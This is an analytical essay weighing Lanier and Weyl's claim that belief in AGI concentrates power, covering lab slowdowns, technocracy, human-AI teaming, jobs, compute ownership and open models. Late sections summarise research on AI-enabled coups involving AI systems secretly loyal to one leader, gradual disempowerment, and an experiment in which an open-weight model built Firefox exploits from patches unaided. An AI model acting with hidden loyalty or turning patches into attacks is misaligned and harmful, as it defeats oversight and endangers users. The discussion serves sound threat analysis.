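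AI companies have recently acted as if they had a choice. In September 2026, as Brinsa notes, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (making a model's goals match what people want). He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse, and plans to wait 14 days before using each new model for research into greater capabilities.

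One company's delay may change very little. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in its December reaction to the essay that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue, and its competitors have not stopped. Barnett and colleagues would predict such a small effect for a company acting alone, but the estimate doesn't cover a delay by all the leading companies together. Mowshowitz thinks time is running out, but still writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), "We could stop the labs."

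OpenAI proposed something closer to a joint limit on the same day. According to The Next Web, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman suggested that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. People who believed the outcome was fixed would have no reason to propose this, unless they wanted credit for trying. A limit could also suit companies that are ahead, if it kept others from catching up.

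Lanier would probably dislike the wording, which again treats AI as a being that might surpass people. But the belief in autonomous AI, which has driven the race, now also provides the main argument for slowing it. If the companies thought of their models only as collaborations among writers, they would have reason to pay the writers but not to delay the next model.

An agreement also needs a measurement that competitors can check. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which is low when a model predicts text well. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but warned that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to lead companies to use more reinforcement learning.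 They would then put less effort into text prediction and more into the training that turns models into agents.

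## Can technology that assists people be told apart from technology that replaces them?

Lanier and Weyl want software that complements people instead of replacing them. An investor or a health minister following that advice would need to tell the two kinds apart before paying for either. The year before the WIRED essay, Weyl had worked on the related problem of distinguishing between kinds of designers.

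### Weyl against the technocrats

*Why I Am Not A Technocrat* (Weyl, 2019) describes technocracy as the view that experts trained in formal methods should make most policy, and that the public should judge only the results. Weyl thinks every formal model leaves out something important, and that outsiders often notice it before the experts do. For example, Brasília's planners designed the city to look impressive from above, and its residents got congested roads and empty open spaces.

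His sharpest observation is that experts exchange papers and argue in seminars because votes and survey answers would leave out most of what they want to say, yet they expect the public to tell them everything through votes, clicks and purchases.

Weyl wants designers to balance three goals. Optimality is how well a design performs within its own model, fidelity is how closely the model fits the world, and legibility is how easily outsiders can understand and criticise the design. A more faithful model is usually more complicated and harder for outsiders to understand. Weyl would accept a design that performs worse within its model if the people affected could correct the system. He admits that nobody can measure legibility properly. He says one proposal for identifying rules that are "obvious" to use would classify chess as obvious and any normal conversation as extremely complicated.

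Weyl counts AI alignment among the technocratic projects, along with his own field of mechanism design, in which economists write rules for auctions and votes so that self-interested people produce a good result. He argues that asking how to make a very powerful AI good is like asking how to make a brilliant dictator serve the public, when most democrats would rather not have a dictator. And if a small group can never write down everything that matters, it can't solve the alignment problem as it has posed it. Weyl wants AI designers to aim for legibility and institutions to prevent any few minds, human or artificial, from holding too much power. He says people can accept this without thinking that humans are special.

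*Response to Glen Weyl on Technocracy and the Rationalist Community*, a reply on the website LessWrong, points out that alignment researchers already try to make AI systems understandable. It adds that solving alignment would make legibility unnecessary, because people would have chosen the system's goals and would therefore know them. This misses Weyl's worry, since the imaginary courier company also knew its program's goal but left its drivers' exhaustion out of the formula. The reply is stronger when it questions how ordinary people could help expose corruption in an auction of radio frequencies, even if someone explained the rules clearly.

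### The exchange with Alexander

Scott Alexander (2021), in *Contra Weyl On Technocracy*, complained that Weyl had packed five separate choices into one word. A government can plan from above or let things grow from below. It can follow a fixed procedure or rely on judgement, be more or less democratic, and prefer expert or popular opinion. It can also consult the people a policy will affect, or not. Weyl's examples don't even fit his definition, Alexander argued, since the New York planner Robert Moses had no formal training in planning, and Brasília's architect never tested his ideas on a smaller town. Compulsory vaccination and America's interstate highways fit the charge of technocracy at least as well, and Alexander thinks they succeeded. (A third blogger, in *On Scott contra Weyl*, notes that the highway planners changed some routes after protests, which is what Weyl would have wanted.)

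Alexander likes fixed procedures because they are hard to manipulate. A formula that divides a state into compact voting districts might slightly favour one party by accident, but a committee of that party's politicians would deliberately favour it far more. Anyone can also inspect the formula, which isn't possible with a hunch. This complicates Weyl's argument, because a mechanical rule can be more legible than human judgement.

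Alexander's only comment on the passage about AI was that it would be "kinder to everyone involved to just pass over it entirely", so he never answered the comparison with the dictator.

In *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*, which Alexander published on his own site, Weyl conceded that he knew less about the rationalists, the movement around Yudkowsky and Alexander, than his essay had suggested. He denied opposing mechanisms, since he was best known for designing them. He wanted designers to justify their mechanisms in terms that people with other ways of thinking accept. He claimed that most of the technology people actually use came from inventors who shared his doubts about technocracy, such as Engelbart and Lanier. He referred readers to the WIRED essay for his views on AI.

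*It's like poetry, they rhyme* quotes a comment exchange in which the two men reached their central disagreement. Alexander wrote that he still had trouble pinning down Weyl's position. His best guess was that Weyl wanted expert planners to use very simple ideas and consult the population carefully first. Weyl asked whether Alexander saw no difference between the philosophies of Engelbart and Marvin Minsky. Engelbart, whose team demonstrated an early desktop-style computer system in 1968, wanted to strengthen human thinking, while Minsky, a founder of AI research, wanted to build machines that think. Weyl agreed that it would be good to define this difference more precisely, but asked whether the lack of a definition was a reason to ignore the difference.

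The difference may be real even if nobody can define it, but Weyl's pairs sort people by what they hoped for, which is a poor guide to what their inventions did. Minsky also invented the confocal microscope, which lets biologists see thin slices of living tissue without replacing anyone. The personal computers that descend from Engelbart's work eliminated typing pools. Weyl suggested comparing the internet with GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, to see which approach produces useful things. Hundreds of millions of people now use GPT-3's successors, so the comparison no longer supports his argument.

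Critics also say that Weyl's own proposals are expert designs. *Why Glen Weyl is a technocrat* attacks the COVID-19 plan he helped write at Harvard, which called for hiring 100,000 people to test and trace, and whose key points never used the words "mask", "vaccine" or "uncertainty". Missing words are a crude way to judge a plan, and quadratic voting, which Weyl promoted in *Radical Markets*, is a better example. Each voter gets a budget of credits, and casting *n* votes on an issue takes *n*² of them. The first vote takes one credit, the second three more and the third five more, so people buy extra votes only on what they care about most. Anyone can follow this rule, but very few people can follow the proof that the outcome is efficient, or would notice that the proof assumes voters don't collude. Weyl largely accepts the criticism and calls the book technocratic himself. His remedy is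 more public discussion, but *On Scott contra Weyl* doubts that many citizens will join in, because most find policy boring.

### Three tests on one scan

A specific tool is easier to judge than two philosophies. In ordinary Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* on a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in which software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. Interim results showed 44 percent fewer readings. That is 1,120 readings for every 1,000 women instead of 2,000, as would happen if 880 mammograms had one reader and 120 had two.

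One test of whether this software assists radiologists or replaces them is who makes the decision. A radiologist still decides whether to call a woman back, so the software seems to assist. But the software determines which scans get a second reader, and it has replaced that reader on 880 of every 1,000 scans. And a radiologist who agreed with every mark on the screen would not really be making the decision.

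Another test is whether the results would get worse without the person. Hospitals could measure this by comparing how well software reads scans alone and with a radiologist. But the result would apply only to the version tested. If next year's version does just as well alone, the software will have gone from assisting radiologists to replacing them, whatever its designers intended.

Under a test based on bargaining power, the same software can count as assisting people in one region and replacing them in another. Where radiologists are scarce, software that leaves them less to read shortens waits, and the hospital still needs to keep all of them. In a region with plenty of radiologists, the hospital can leave its next vacancy unfilled and resist the next pay claim.

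In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, the MIT economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) propose the most developed test, which is related to bargaining power. They ask whether a technology makes people's expertise more valuable, and they describe three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. The first directs the work so closely that "any kid with a screwdriver" can do it, so the airline no longer needs to pay for training. The second helps qualified mechanics diagnose difficult faults, but also helps beginners compete with veterans. The third trains mechanics to repair spacecraft, a field where hardly anyone has a job to lose. Only the third passes without qualification, because it creates new expert work, and they admit that such tools may be rare.

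Acemoglu and colleagues also compare two real phone apps. One gives cleaners with disabilities step-by-step advice and checks their finished work by camera. The other is Amazon's app for hiring, monitoring and dismissing delivery drivers. They guess that the two use much the same technology, and say that the difference is "intention rather than technology". If so, nobody can tell the two kinds of app apart by examining the code. They add that employers might eventually find it more profitable to use the cleaners' app for surveillance.

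The economist Joshua Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, finds a paradox in the definition used by Acemoglu and colleagues. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that spreads it widely also makes it cheaper. Universal education ended the premium that literate people earned when few could read, but nobody calls education bad for workers. Acemoglu and colleagues could reply that they class such technologies as ambiguous rather than harmful. Gans's other objection, that people can't reliably predict what a tool will do to jobs, is harder to answer. *The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, agrees with him because the effects depend on millions of decisions by businesses.

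One such decision is how to divide up the work. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025), an AI model redesigned a hypothetical government team of eight. It estimated that AI tools could largely do the work that takes up 26 of one analyst's 37 weekly hours, and that colleagues in a similar role could absorb the other 11. It also identified 11 hours of new work for another employee, including three spent checking AI-written reports for plausible mistakes. Every tool in this exercise helps with part of a job, and whether anyone loses their job depends on what the manager does with the hours left over.

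### Do people still improve on AI alone?

Lanier and Weyl say that people working with AI usually do better than AI alone. If this is true, employers have a selfish reason to keep people, and the missing definition matters less.

Chess used to be the standard evidence for this distinction. In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters by running several chess programs and choosing well among their suggestions. But Gwern observed that human mistakes were soon deciding games of this kind, known as "advanced chess", so the example was out of date before the WIRED essay appeared.

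Alexander argued against Weyl with a case from psychiatry. In 1965 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg published a rule for telling psychotic patients from neurotic ones. It adds three of a patient's scores on a personality test, subtracts two others, and diagnoses psychosis if the total is 45 or more. The rule was more accurate than the clinicians. Alexander writes that clinicians who saw the rule's result and could overrule it usually still did worse than the rule alone, even after researchers warned them that this would happen. He wasn't sure how far this applies to larger social decisions.

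An expert can make a good system's results worse by overruling its correct answers. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no diagnoses right, while a doctor working alone gets 70. The doctor sees the AI's answers and overrules 20 of them. If 6 of those answers were wrong and 14 were right, the pair gets 90 + 6 − 14 = 82. The doctor does much better with the AI than alone, but the hospital would have got more diagnoses right by using the AI alone. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) argues that working together may help because people and AI make different mistakes. That difference is necessary, but the doctor must also recognise which mistakes are the AI's.

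The broadest review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Adding AI helped most where people were better than the AI to begin with, but where the AI was better, adding people made the results worse. Combinations also did better at creating content than at making decisions. The experiments tested systems much weaker than today's, so if the pattern still holds, adding people now makes the results worse on more tasks than it did then.

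Recent medical studies are impressive, but most don't test Lanier and Weyl's claim. In the Swedish trial, screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it, and produced no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 percent less common, though this could be due to chance. The trial is good evidence that radiologists do better with AI than without it, but it can't support Lanier and Weyl's claim because it had no group in which AI read the scans alone.

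Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) compares the company's diagnostic system with general physicians on simulated cases in which both could ask questions and order tests. On very hard published cases, the AI was right 83 percent of the time and physicians with reference materials were right 36 percent of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent. These figures don't cover physicians using the AI. A physician might still catch some of its errors, but with a gap that wide would have to be very selective about overruling it.

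Lanier and Weyl's "usually" is wrong for diagnoses and other decisions with a right answer, once the AI is clearly better than the person. It is closer to true for work such as choosing research questions, where models are still weak. A hospital may also want a doctor present for reasons unrelated to accuracy, for instance because a patient wants somebody to be responsible.

### Does belief in AI steer investment?

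Lanier and Weyl also argue that investors who think AI is the future neglect companies that find new ways for people to provide services, and fund more automation instead.

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson gave the best-known version of this worry in *The Turing Trap* (2022). He imagines an inventor automating all the work of ancient Greece, such as herding sheep and making pots. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure but no vaccines or aircraft, because most later progress came from doing new things rather than from doing old things with less labour. The trap of the title is that machines that imitate workers also weaken their bargaining position, and people who have lost their economic power may lack the political power to demand a share of the wealth. Brynjolfsson thinks that engineers, executives and governments all favour automation too much. The United States, for example, taxes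 wages more heavily than returns on equipment.

His Greek example works only for machines limited to existing tasks. AGI, if it came, could develop the vaccine too, but it would strengthen the argument about bargaining.

Most of the history comes from Acemoglu's research. New kinds of work have repeatedly offset automation, and more than 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialties that didn't exist in 1940. Siddarth and colleagues, including Acemoglu, report that new tasks roughly balanced automation in the United States from 1947 to 1987, but automation then outpaced them. Workers' share of value added in American manufacturing fell from 74 percent in 1981 to 46 percent in 2016, according to Acemoglu and colleagues. Belief in modern AI can't explain much of this change because, as Siddarth and colleagues acknowledge, the automation didn't rely on what people now call AI,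 though they trace it to robotics that grew out of AI research in the 1980s.

They also argue that machines performing at about the human level displace the most people, since much weaker or much stronger machines are poor substitutes. Their example of a good target is DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a task that people do badly and medical researchers need done. But a machine that far surpasses people at their existing jobs replaces them more thoroughly, as power looms replaced handloom weavers. AlphaFold displaces few people because few made a living predicting protein shapes.

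Managers can have reasons to automate that have nothing to do with ideology and that renaming AI wouldn't change. A firm might produce $100 million of value a year, of which skilled workers get $60 million because the firm can't do without them. If machines cut output to $95 million but let the firm pay workers only $45 million, the owners' share rises from $40 million to $50 million. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at workers who earn more than they could elsewhere.

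Belief in AGI could also discourage spending on technology that assists people, a possibility Acemoglu and colleagues mention briefly. A hospital might consider a $1 million system that trains its nurses and saves $300,000 a year. The system would pay for itself in three years and four months. A manager who expects AGI to take over the work in three years would turn it down, even if AGI never arrives. This effect is plausible, but nobody knows how common it is. Acemoglu and colleagues call the AI field's devotion to AGI an "ideological vision", but they say that no authoritative estimates exist of how much AI effort goes into automation. They rely on anecdotes and their own reading of the industry.

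They also argue that AI will mostly prove better at collaborating than at automating, because an automated system has to be nearly flawless to be useful. But a flawed system can be useful if it is good enough for its price. Translation software still makes mistakes, yet their paper notes that US employment of professional translators has already declined modestly.

### The jobs figures

Lanier and Weyl put employment at under 10 percent of the workforce for today's technology sector and 30 to 40 percent for the leading industries of the 1960s. The first figure is about right. The industry association CompTIA counted some 12 million technology workers in 2019, or roughly 8 percent of the workforce, including technical staff at banks and hospitals. The second is right only if "leading industries" is defined very broadly. Government payroll statistics show that all of manufacturing employed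 a little over a quarter of non-farm workers during the 1960s, and adding construction and mining brings the total to about a third. Carmakers and their suppliers employed under 2 percent. Lanier and Weyl are therefore comparing one modern sector with almost all of manufacturing, construction and mining. The modern figure also depends on classification. Amazon has created more than 1.5 million jobs since 2000, mostly in warehouses and delivery, which statisticians don't normally count as technology jobs.

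Studies from 2026 offer mixed evidence on how AI is affecting jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, though the title of their paper begins *No Widespread Displacement*. France's central bank found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total employment in those occupations. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially, and youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. The data firm Revelio Labs put worldwide call centre employment 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak, but the industry's association in the Philippines says its members added about 60,000 workers in 2025.

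The American and French results are consistent with AI mainly helping people who already have jobs. A lawyer who drafts contracts twice as fast with AI may keep the job and even earn more, while the firm hires fewer graduates to write first drafts. Measures of exposure can't separate these effects because they count the tasks AI could do, and the lawyer does many of the same tasks the graduates would have done.

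## Does the idea of AGI concentrate power, or does the technology?

In the WIRED essay, Lanier and Weyl blame belief in AGI for concentrating power. They argue that it lets a few builders and investors keep the rewards of many people's work, then sets off a race between states that pushes both sides towards central control. But a company can automate jobs to weaken its workers' bargaining position without believing anything about machine minds, and a few companies might come to dominate AI simply because it is so expensive to build.

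Lanier and Weyl are vaguest about how the belief makes the builders rich. They observe that the richest companies, people and regions tend to be those closest to the biggest data-gathering computers, and that concentrated wealth "happens to align with" the rise of AI as a vision of the future. Both observations would also hold if the computers made people rich first and the vision came later.

Their account of the race has held up well. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang write that "If we slow down, China wins" is the main argument American laboratories and officials make against binding rules. But a government doesn't have to think AI is autonomous to race for it. The United States and the Soviet Union raced to build missiles without expecting them to replace human judgement.

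### The comparison with Soviet planning

In *How AI Fails Us*, the fuller statement of the argument, Siddarth and colleagues try to measure how few people direct the money. They write that Microsoft invested $1 billion in a single year in developing GPT-3 through OpenAI, which had about 150 employees. That is $6.7 million per employee, which they say is roughly the ratio of Soviet investment in 1975 to the staff of Gosplan, the state planning agency. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At that level of spending, OpenAI would need 7,500 employees to bring the ratio down to what it was in 2021.

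The comparison proves little. Microsoft invested in the whole company, and training GPT-3 probably cost around $5 million. Norway's oil fund had more than $1 trillion and about 500 staff in 2021, or over $2 billion per employee, but it spreads its money across thousands of companies that make their own decisions. A high ratio of money to staff is therefore not enough to show central planning.

Siddarth and colleagues make a better argument when they extend Weyl's criticism of technocrats to Soviet planners. The planners could not see enough of what happened in factories and on farms, and local managers quietly made many of the decisions instead. Siddarth and colleagues expect that engineers who choose, on everyone's behalf, what an AI system should maximise will miss just as much.

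They also point out that optimists and pessimists about AGI both want to entrust it to a few people, whether brilliant ones who will build it and share the benefits or careful ones who will keep it under control. O'Sullivan similarly criticizes executives who say that superintelligence is inevitable and that only they can make it safe.

For this reason, Siddarth and colleagues call the race between China and the West a false choice. They note that Westerners rightly criticise China's social credit system, which can restrict a person's access to trains and schools, but that Western companies increasingly use opaque programs to decide who gets a job, a loan or affordable insurance. Rejected applicants have little chance to appeal. A country that wins the race by extending such systems would give up part of what it was trying to defend. The warning is fair, although a Western applicant can still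 sue the lender or vote for a government that will regulate it.

Some critics blame capitalism instead, since companies will use any method that raises profits. Siddarth and colleagues answer that the numbers social media companies maximise, such as clicks, are poor measures even of profit. An angry user may click all evening and then delete the app. Companies choose these numbers because a program can count them easily, a habit that Siddarth and colleagues trace to the AI way of thinking. Their argument explains the form of the harm, but not why so few companies are in a position to cause it.

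### What it costs to compete

Cost is a simpler explanation for the concentration of power. The most expensive training run cost under $1 million a decade ago. According to Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, it cost hundreds of millions by July 2026, roughly ten times as much as in 2023. Epoch AI projected in 2024 that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, which only the best-funded organisations could afford. Hardware made up 47 to 67 percent of development costs, and researchers' pay made up another 29 to 49 percent.

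Even these figures leave out most of the spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about $5 billion of computing for research and development in 2024, and that only a tenth of it went into the final training runs of released models. The rest went into experiments and other preparation. Running the models for customers is a further cost. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

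High development costs favour the company with the most customers. If two companies each spend $500 million on equally good models, the one with 100 million customers can recover its money by charging each of them $5, while the one with a million customers has to charge $500. The larger company would have this advantage even if everyone involved thought of the models as collaborations among writers.

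But costs partly depend on beliefs. In December 2015, when the largest training runs were still cheap, OpenAI's founders announced pledges of $1 billion because they wanted to build AGI. OpenAI then made its models much larger, which helped to create the costs that now keep others out. Belief probably matters less today, because more of the money comes from customers, who can pay for working code without having an opinion about AGI. Epoch AI says that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when demand for coding and similar tasks surged.

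### Who has the computers

Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 separate the companies that own AI chips from those that use them.

| Group | Share of the world's AI computing capacity |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, as owners | 71% |
| Chinese companies, as owners | just over 5% |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as users | 20–30% |
| The leading AI laboratories inside Google and Meta, as users | about 15% |

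Epoch AI's figures show that ownership of computing capacity has become more concentrated since the start of 2024, when the five largest owners had 63 percent. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies most closely identified with AGI, own very little of it and rent almost all the capacity they use from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other cloud companies.

More than half of the capacity probably serves other purposes. Some of it is used to run smaller companies' models or generate images, and some to select the posts and advertisements people see. In mid-2025, outsiders estimated that about half of Meta's computing went to such recommendations. The recommendation programs are now large transformers too, and Meta pays for them because they keep people on Instagram longer.

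The balance may change soon. Epoch AI gives a deliberately simple illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20 percent of the world's computing capacity and quadruple their computing every year while the total triples. Their share would reach 40 percent in about two and a half years and 80 percent in about five. Growth at this rate would require enormous investment, since spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world output.

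### A test of the two explanations

If belief in AGI is the main cause of concentration, similar industries without that belief should have more competitors, but if cost is the main cause, they should be about as concentrated as AI.

Cloud computing is highly concentrated, though it was not originally sold on the promise of AGI. Amazon began renting out servers in 2006 to companies that wanted somewhere to run their websites. Amazon, Microsoft and Google now take about 60 percent of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure. Internet search is even more concentrated, with Google handling around 90 percent of it, but is a less clear example because of its ties to the belief in AGI. Larry Page, Google's co-founder, said in 2000 that AI would be "the ultimate version of Google", and Lanier and Weyl themselves mention that people point to search as proof of AI's value.

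Cryptocurrency is an even harder test for Lanier and Weyl. Siddarth and colleagues cite it as an industry where greed did different kinds of harm. Bitcoin's early users wanted money that no central authority could control, which is close to the opposite of the ideology the 2020 essay describes. Mining bitcoin nevertheless pays best on a large scale, and two groups of miners, Foundry and AntPool, have at times directed about half of the network's computing power. Miners can leave these groups whenever they like, so the control is looser than Google's, but a belief in decentralisation has not been enough to prevent this concentration.

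An AI crash might increase the concentration of power even as it weakened belief in AGI. Tom Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that, as happened with American railroads, a bust could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. If investors lost faith in AGI, Google could still pay its bills from advertising, while a start-up that depended on their money might have to sell itself.

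These cases suggest that AI would have been a concentrated industry even without the idea of AGI. The idea may still have contributed, because it attracted money before there were many customers and directed that money towards general systems. It may also make governments more willing to protect the leading companies. A stronger test would compare companies with similar costs and different beliefs, to see whether those that want autonomous machines keep more control. The Chinese companies that give their models away provide part of that test.

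### Cheaper models and open ones

Prices are falling quickly for anyone who doesn't need the newest model. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1,300 would cost $100 a year later and less than $8 the year after that. The cost can fall much faster on a single test. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 750-fold in less than eighteen months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

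Copying is also cheaper than exploring. If nine tenths of a leading developer's research spending goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer can skip much of it. Users of an open-weight model avoid paying even for the final training run, because they can download the trained weights and run them on rented chips. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an estimate that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones.

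So the cost of being first is rising while the cost of any particular ability falls. Which trend matters depends on the user. A translation agency can wait a year for a cheaper model, but an army can't, nor can a company defending its network against attackers who have the latest model. Open-weight models also depend on companies that can afford to train them and choose to release them. In November 2026, Alibaba launched its flagship, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights.

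### China and Taiwan

Lanier and Weyl wrote that the Chinese Communist Party would naturally welcome AI as a version of its own ideology. Six years later, the best open-weight models are Chinese. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led them on the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, as Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

A user in Brazil can download such a model, change it and run it without asking Moonshot or the Chinese government. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI from a centrally governed country must tighten central control. Such models also count against the argument that wanting autonomous machines makes a laboratory keep everything "inside the box". DeepSeek's founder has said his company is trying to build AGI, yet it gives away models that outsiders can study and improve.

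However, the releases don't show that China has become more pluralist. Chinese companies still train their models to avoid subjects that the government forbids, and citizens have no more say in how the government uses AI at home. The releases also have a commercial explanation. China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. By giving its model away, a company that is behind can gain users and free help from outside programmers, and make it harder for rivals to charge for their models.

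Lanier and Weyl predicted that authoritarian governments would face pressure to let citizens help build technology if they wanted to keep up. Open models partly fit this prediction, although most of the people they empower live abroad. The essay was less accurate about what would decide the race. Lanier and Weyl answered the usual story about China's data by pointing to its hidden labellers, but chips got little attention in either account. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 percent of the AI computing capacity shipped since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

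The essay's hopeful example is Taiwan. It says that almost half the population had joined a national platform where citizens share and govern data, and that the country had recorded only 49 cases of Covid-19.

Lanier and Weyl don't name the platform or give a source. The best match is probably Join, a government website for petitions and public consultations. Tang has cited about 10 million visitors to the site, in a country of about 23 million people. Visiting a website to read a petition is a much weaker form of participation than governing data, so the figure is likely to mislead even if the count is right.

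The Covid figure was correct. Taiwan had recorded 49 cases by 12 March 2020, three days before WIRED published the essay, and ended the year with about 800 cases and seven deaths. Lanier and Weyl's claim that the participatory tools were "critical" to this success is harder to support. Volunteer programmers used data released by the government to build popular maps showing which pharmacies had masks in stock. But officials also inspected flights from Wuhan from the end of December, closed the border, linked health insurance records to travel records, and tracked the phones of people in quarantine so that police could check on anyone who left home. Linking records and tracking phones are the kind of central data collection the essay wanted democracies to do without. New Zealand also kept its numbers very low in 2020, with strict border controls and no comparable platform.

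### People who expect AGI and fear its owners

The idea of AGI has also produced some of the most detailed warnings about concentrated power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that a would-be dictator needs soldiers to obey and officials to keep the state running. Coups often fail because those people refuse, and machines that could do their work would remove that obstacle. The three worry especially about AI systems loyal to one leader, perhaps secretly, and about a small group having sole access to the most capable models.

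*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose power without a coup. Governments and companies have to take some account of ordinary people because they need them as taxpayers, workers and customers. If machines supply more of what these institutions need, that pressure weakens, even if nobody intends it. Governments funded mainly by oil already show a mild form of this, since they can often ignore citizens who pay little tax.

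Lanier and Weyl fear the same outcome as Kulveit and Douglas but disagree with them about what gives people leverage. Lanier and Weyl argue that people remain necessary and lose power because nobody notices their work, so recognition and organisation could restore that power. Kulveit and Douglas argue that people lose power because they stop being necessary. Recognition would then come too late, and citizens would have to secure rights and a share of ownership while institutions still need them.

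The pseudonymous forecaster nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, estimates about a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people will control humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers want, and it rests largely on personal guesses. Most of the probability involves a head of government, either an autocrat whose country overtakes the democracies in AI or an elected leader who joins forces with an AI company. Companies acting without a government account for only about 8 percentage points, mainly because the state can notice their growing power and stop them. If that is right, the race between states is more dangerous than the rewards to founders and investors.

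### One system or many

People who share these fears disagree about the remedy. Some safety researchers would prefer a few tightly controlled models, and the most extreme proposal is a "singleton", one very powerful system that prevents anyone from building a dangerous rival. In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues instead for a "messy" world of many competing models that almost everyone can use. Naam, a technologist and novelist, was born under a dictatorship in Egypt and later worked at Microsoft for thirteen years.

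He argues mainly from history. Concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, while most technologies have done more good than harm despite being misused. In his view, fears of a runaway AI rest on thought experiments, so anyone who wants central control needs extremely strong evidence. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, an interview with the website Superalignment, Naam (2026) adds that broad access lets defenders find the holes in their own software and that people can use different companies' models to check one another. Users can also switch easily between language models, which makes a monopoly harder to keep.

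His argument about the burden of proof works best for technologies whose accidents people can survive and learn from. Rod Deyo, a reader of the first essay, objected that diversity is not always good and asked readers to imagine "a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons".

Which side is right depends on whether defenders can contain the worst misuse. Suppose 20 independent groups have a dangerous model, and each has a 1 percent chance a year of causing a disaster with it. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent, so a single owner with a 5 percent chance of causing one would be safer. But if the other groups can use their models to stop nine out of ten attempts, the chance falls to 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2 percent, which makes many groups safer. Naam accepts something like this condition. He says he would change his mind if he really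 believed that an AI model by itself "could pose a material extinction risk".

An experiment by Epoch AI shows why defence can be difficult. Developers often publish the fix for a security flaw before it reaches everyone's computer. The researchers gave GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, fixes for the Firefox browser that users had not yet received. Without human help, the model worked backwards from the fixes to the flaws and built web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer and send them to an attacker. Bogaart and colleagues report that it succeeded against six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The researchers did not manage to repeat this with Chrome.

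Defenders can use GLM 5.3 too, but Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has to update the browsers of more than 200 million users, while the attacker needs only some of them to visit the page before their browsers update. Mozilla could reduce the attacker's advantage by delivering fixes faster, without any restriction on models. This works for software because a company can send out a new version within hours. Nobody can update the human immune system that quickly, so the case for wide access is weaker if models can help people make biological weapons.

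Naam also describes a middle position, in which several companies compete with closed models. He thinks this would be far less risky than having one laboratory, and that open weights would reduce the risk further. Someone who worries about attackers could accept the competing companies but still oppose releasing the weights of the most dangerous models, because nobody can recall them once people have copied them.

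### Letting citizens set the pace

Landemore and Tang don't want any single company or government to decide how fast AI advances. After Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September 2026, Altman agreed within hours and Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have also asked Washington to support an international slowdown. But Landemore and Tang argue that no company or country will slow down unless it trusts the others to do the same.

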